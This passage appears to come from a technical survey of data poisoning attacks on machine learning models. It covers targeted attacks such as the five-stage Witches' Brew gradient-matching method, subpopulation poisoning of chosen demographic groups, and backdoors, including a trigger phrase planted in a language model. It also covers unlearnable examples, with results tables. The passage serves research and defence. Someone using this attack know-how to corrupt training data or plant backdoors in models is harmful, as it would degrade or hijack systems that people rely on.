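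Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, tried to repair a model without its training data. Their method needs only a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption. The developer briefly trains the damaged model on these examples, which strengthens the corruption, and records how the parameters change. Subtracting a multiple of that change from the damaged model should weaken the corruption. The method recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels and nearly eliminated backdoors. Gradient cancelling would be a harder test. Its poisoned images can keep their correct labels and contain no common trigger, so a developer might struggle to find examples with the same kind of corruption.

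## Attacks aimed at one input or one group

Restoring a model's accuracy repairs most of the harm from an indiscriminate attack. Other attackers want the model to make mistakes on one chosen input, on one group of inputs, or on any input that carries a trigger. They try not to lower overall accuracy, because a developer who sees normal test results has no reason to withhold the model.

### How the objective and the measure change

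The developer still trains on the poisoned data and obtains parameters ŵ. Only the attacker's side of the bilevel problem changes:

- An indiscriminate attacker maximizes L(D_val, ŵ), the loss on all the validation data.
- A targeted attacker minimizes the loss on one input x_t paired with a wrong label y_adv.
- A subpopulation attacker maximizes the loss on a group of inputs while keeping it low elsewhere.
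- A backdoor attacker minimizes the loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's label, while keeping the loss on ordinary inputs low.

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues measure all of these by their target damage and collateral damage. Target damage is the rise in the error rate on inputs the attacker wants to affect, and collateral damage is the rise on inputs the attacker wants to leave alone. In an indiscriminate attack, every input is a target, so there is no collateral damage.

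An attack on one input either works or fails, so researchers repeat it and report a success rate. For a backdoor, they add the trigger to test inputs from other classes and count how many receive the attacker's label. They need to test a subpopulation attack on unseen members of the group because, as *Fragile Giants* (2024) points out, the attacker targets a kind of input without knowing the exact examples.

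A model can resist one kind of attack and be very vulnerable to another. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, random label flips hardly affected the random forest, but a backdoor planted in it worked on every triggered MNIST image even when only 5% of the training set was poisoned. The clean data hardly counteract the trigger, as was also the case with the trigger phrase that 250 documents planted in a language model.

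The following numbers are invented to show how an overall measure can miss damage to a group. Suppose that a group makes up 2% of the test data and its accuracy falls by 50 points, while accuracy elsewhere stays the same. Overall accuracy then falls by

0.02 × 50 = 1 point

In a test set of 1,000 inputs, that drop means ten extra mistakes. If accuracy is near 90%, the standard error from sampling is about 0.95 points, so the developer could easily dismiss the drop as chance. A fall of 1 point outside the group would lower overall accuracy by another 0.98 points, almost as much as the collapse inside the group does.

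### Witches' Brew: one chosen image

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, targeted single images in deep networks that the victim trains from scratch. In their example, the attacker wants a luggage-screening system to classify one particular bag as safe, and the system works normally on everything else.

The simplest attack would be to add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, but a person checking the data might notice. Geiping and colleagues instead make slight changes to correctly labelled images, so that training on them pushes the model in the same direction as the mislabelled target would. Let g_t be the loss gradient for the target image with the wrong label, and g_p the summed gradient of the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker minimizes

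1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

This is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. The attack has five stages:

1. Take a network trained on clean data and keep its parameters fixed.
2. Choose some training images from the class that the attacker wants the model to predict for the target.
3. Change their pixels at random, each by at most ε on the scale from 0 to 255.
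4. Adjust the changes for 250 steps to align the gradients, shifting and flipping the images at random as the victim's training will.
5. Repeat from eight random starts and keep the best result.

Like gradient cancelling, this attack works with fixed model parameters and needs no training inside the loop. It uses a clean model and pushes it towards one mistake, whereas gradient cancelling uses the parameters of a damaged model, where training should stop. The gradient-cancelling experiments used an adapted version of this attack as a baseline.

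Geiping and colleagues proved that if the training gradient stays sufficiently aligned with g_t and the learning rate is small enough, every training step lowers the loss on the mislabelled target. But the attacker can align the gradients at only one set of parameters, and the victim's model passes through many others. In their measurements, the average alignment stayed positive throughout poisoned training but became negative during clean training.

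Each CIFAR-10 setting was tested on ten random pairs of target image and wrong class, with eight new victim models trained per pair. The attack counted as successful only if the model predicted the chosen wrong class. With 500 of the 50,000 training images altered (1%) and ε = 16, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18. In the same kind of test, the network's accuracy on clean images fell from 92.22% to 92.08%.

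When the victim trained with the random shifts and flips from the fourth stage, the attack succeeded 91.25% of the time if the attacker had prepared for them and 32.5% if not. On a stricter benchmark with ε = 8 and 100 trials, it succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, where four older attacks never succeeded. The same poison worked only 8% of the time on VGG11, which has a different architecture.

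The attack also worked on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. Altering 0.05% of them with ε = 8 succeeded on ResNet-18 in eight of ten cases, each tested on only one victim model. Crafting the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor.

### How much depends on the target

Averaging over random targets hides large differences in how often attacks on them succeed. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues used the same attack on 100 test images of planes, aiming for each of the nine wrong classes. They altered 1% of the training data and trained eight victim models per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%. Of the 900 attacks, 58.67% worked on all eight models, while 17.44% had a success rate below 40%.

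They looked for a way to predict this without running an attack. They trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each and recorded how often the networks labeled each test image correctly across all epochs. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time for the 50 planes that the networks recognized most reliably and 93.83% of the time for the 50 they recognized least reliably.

Part of this contrast is unsurprising, because an attack has little to change when clean networks already misclassify an image most of the time. Clean networks labelled one of the "easy" targets, a car, correctly less than 3% of the time. The score is also much less useful for typical images. Its correlation with attack success was −0.144 among 200 randomly chosen planes, and the score showed no consistent pattern on TinyImageNet.

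Hard target images remained harder to attack than easy ones even when much more of the training data was altered. In a test with ten hard images, raising the altered share of the training data from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%. Altering 0.25% was enough to reach a 97.5% success rate on ten easy images.

### Poisoning a group

The subpopulation attacker in the work by Jagielski and colleagues can only add examples. This attacker knows the victim's architecture and loss but not the training data, and has a separate dataset from the same source. The researchers define groups in two ways:

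- FeatureMatch uses recorded attributes, such as race and age, and selects everyone with a given combination.
- ClusterMatch needs no such records. The attacker trains a network on the separate dataset, uses its last layer to turn each example into a list of numbers, and divides the examples into 100 clusters.

ClusterMatch usually did more damage. On CIFAR-10, attacks on clusters based on the network's last layer caused an average target damage of 32.7 points in the five worst-hit groups, compared with 18.7 for clusters based on raw pixels. A group that the network already represents separately is easier to mislabel without affecting other images.

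To poison a group of m training examples, the attacker takes αm similar examples from the separate dataset and gives them all the same wrong label, the one that produces the highest loss. The table shows the results for α = 1, averaged over the five worst-hit clusters for each model. Damage is in percentage points. VGG-16 is an image network pre-trained on ImageNet, and BERT is a pre-trained language model.

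| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Target damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 80.3% | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, all layers trained | 86.3% | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Faces, VGG-16, last layer trained | 84.6% | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| Faces, VGG-16, all layers trained | 96.3% | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Film reviews, BERT, last layers trained | 88.9% | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Film reviews, BERT, all layers trained | 91.3% | 12.9 | 0.5 |
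| Adult census data, small network | 83.7% | 34.3 | 1.4 |

Training every layer made the models more accurate but more vulnerable, perhaps because a flexible network can learn a separate rule for a small group. In the worst case, error on one CIFAR-10 group rose by 73.8 points. The paper's introduction gives 126 poisoned images for this attack, but its results list an average group size of 144. Both numbers are less than 0.6% of the 25,000 clean training images.

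These figures describe the worst-hit groups, which the researchers chose after measuring the damage. Small groups have few test examples, so some of them probably ranked among the worst hit by chance. One group of faces lost exactly 40 points at all three levels of poison, which suggests it had only a few test images. An attacker who has to choose a group in advance should expect to do less damage.

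The collateral damage outside the targeted group is small per image but affects far more images. The five CIFAR-10 groups attacked on VGG-16 averaged about 0.7% of the training data. If their share of the test data was similar, a 61.6-point rise in error inside a group lowered overall accuracy by about 0.4 points, while the damage outside it lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points. Some of that 1.3-point drop may be ordinary variation between training runs.

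An attack can also lower a model's accuracy on a chosen group. With α = 2, the census model's accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

Jagielski and colleagues then adjusted the pixels of the mislabelled face images to try to make the attack stronger. One method used the full implicit hypergradient, −MᵀH⁻¹∇V, with the group's loss as V. A faster, one-step version left out the inverse Hessian, which amounts to looking one training step ahead. When only the last layer was trained, plain mislabelling caused 8.4 points of target damage at α = 1, the one-step version 15.5 and the full version 38.6. The one-step version took 40 seconds and the full version 5.4 hours. When all layers were trained, the one-step version did less damage than plain mislabelling, and the full version was too slow to run.

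At α = 2, Sever reduced the damage to four groups of faces from 24–48 points to 17 or 18. TRIM, a defence that discards high-loss examples, eliminated the damage to one group but did not protect another.

### Why some groups are easier to poison

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) measures the difficulty of attacking a group as the smallest poisoning ratio that makes a linear SVM misclassify half of it. The study attacked 12,317 groups in artificial two-dimensional datasets and 2,736 groups in the Adult census data. In one dataset with well-separated classes, the ratio ranged from just over 0.05 to just under 0.36 for the groups shown. In a dataset with overlapping classes, the hardest group shown needed a ratio of only 0.035.

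The gap between two losses predicted how hard a group was to attack. This gap is the lowest clean training loss found for a model that misclassifies at least half the group, minus the clean model's loss on the same data. If the gap is small, a model can get the group wrong and still fit the rest of the data, so the clean data does little to counteract the poisoning. The group's size did not predict difficulty, and neither did the clean model's accuracy or loss on the group.

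This result partly follows from the method, because Rose and colleagues mainly used the 2020 attack that adds one poisoned point at a time, and the theoretical bound for that attack contains the same difference in clean loss. The choice of target model also made a large difference in practice. For one group, the attack needed 87 poisoned points for a target with a low clean loss and 647 for one with a higher loss.

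Similar groups can require very different amounts of poisoned data. Two groups of female clerical workers in the census data were about the same size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. The attack needed a poisoning ratio of 0.02 for the group recorded as "unmarried" and 0.07 for the one recorded as "not in family". All these results come from linear models, and a stronger attack might change which groups need more poisoned data.

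### Unlearnable examples

Unlearnable examples are meant to lower overall accuracy, but they use far more poison than the other attacks. A person who publishes photographs can slightly alter all of them so that a company that trains on them without permission gets a useless model. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) describes the general aim with the familiar bilevel problem, except that the attacker may change every training image slightly.

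One popular method does something simpler. It looks for changes δ that make the training loss as small as possible:

minimize over w and δ: L(X + δ, w)

The method alternates between training a model and adjusting the changes, until the network can rely on the added pattern instead of the objects.

Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, tested what happens when some images stay clean. The table gives ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its range across eight methods of altering images.

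| Share of images altered | Training on all images | Training on the clean ones only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.86% | 93.86% |
| 20% | 92.57–94.02% | 92.38% |
| 40% | 91.16–92.72% | 91.74% |
| 60% | 89.89–90.94% | 87.84% |
| 80% | 85.70–88.11% | 77.36% |
| 100% | 10.39–32.53% | |

Nearly all the damage comes from altering the last fifth of the images. With 80% altered, the network was 8 to 11 points more accurate than one trained only on the clean fifth, so it learned something useful from the altered images. The added pattern doesn't help to classify the clean images, so the network presumably has to learn what the objects in them look like.

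The large drops at 100% are therefore almost useless for predicting the effect of adding a few percent. Even at 20%, none of the methods lowered accuracy by more than 1.3 points. Gradient cancelling lowered the accuracy of the same type of network far more at a poisoning ratio of 0.03, though without limits on pixel values.

### Which comparisons of difficulty hold

In CIFAR-10 tests by Geiping and colleagues, altering 1% of the training images usually flipped the chosen prediction but changed average accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Both measurements come from the same kind of network and poison, so they can be fairly compared. The effects differ partly because a targeted attacker needs only one error, while lowering accuracy by 10 points on 10,000 test images takes 1,000.

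Extra targets quickly use up the poison, as another of their tests shows:

| Target images | Training images altered | Success rate per target | Average number of targets flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1% | 36% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 65% | 2.6 |
| 16 | 4% | 18% | 2.9 |

The amount of clean data an attack must overcome also matters. Jagielski and colleagues proved that if a learner treats each of k groups separately, an attacker can change what it does with one group by adding at most n/k poisoned examples to n clean ones, because only that group's clean examples counteract them. In a hypothetical dataset of 50,000 images split into 100 equal groups, the attacker needs at most 500 poisoned images for one group but up to 50,000 for all of them. Real networks only partly fit this description. Even with twice as many poisoned examples as the group had clean ones, no group's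 accuracy fell to zero.

The reachability thresholds are consistent with this. They were far lower for models that misclassify one image than for models with low overall accuracy, although they are only lower limits.

The ranking reverses if we count errors per poisoned image. Geiping and colleagues altered 500 images to cause about one error, whereas the version of their attack used as a baseline for gradient cancelling altered about 1,000 images and caused roughly 600 errors. That version was allowed to change the images more, but it also had an easier task because any error counted, while a targeted attacker has to cause one particular error, however well the model recognizes that image.

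Altering images also differs slightly from adding them. In the 2023 paper on gradient cancelling, replacing clean images barely increased the accuracy drop at a poisoning rate of 3%, although Xu and colleagues cite that paper when they call such attacks "notably easier". At 1%, the difference is probably negligible. For unlearnable examples, however, the loss of clean data causes most of the damage.

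A 90% success rate and a 14-point accuracy drop measure different things, so they can't be compared directly to tell which attack is stronger. No published experiment appears to give one attacker the same images, pixel limits and amount of poison for both tasks. Such a test would show how much of the gap comes from the objective and how much from the methods and rules researchers have used for each.
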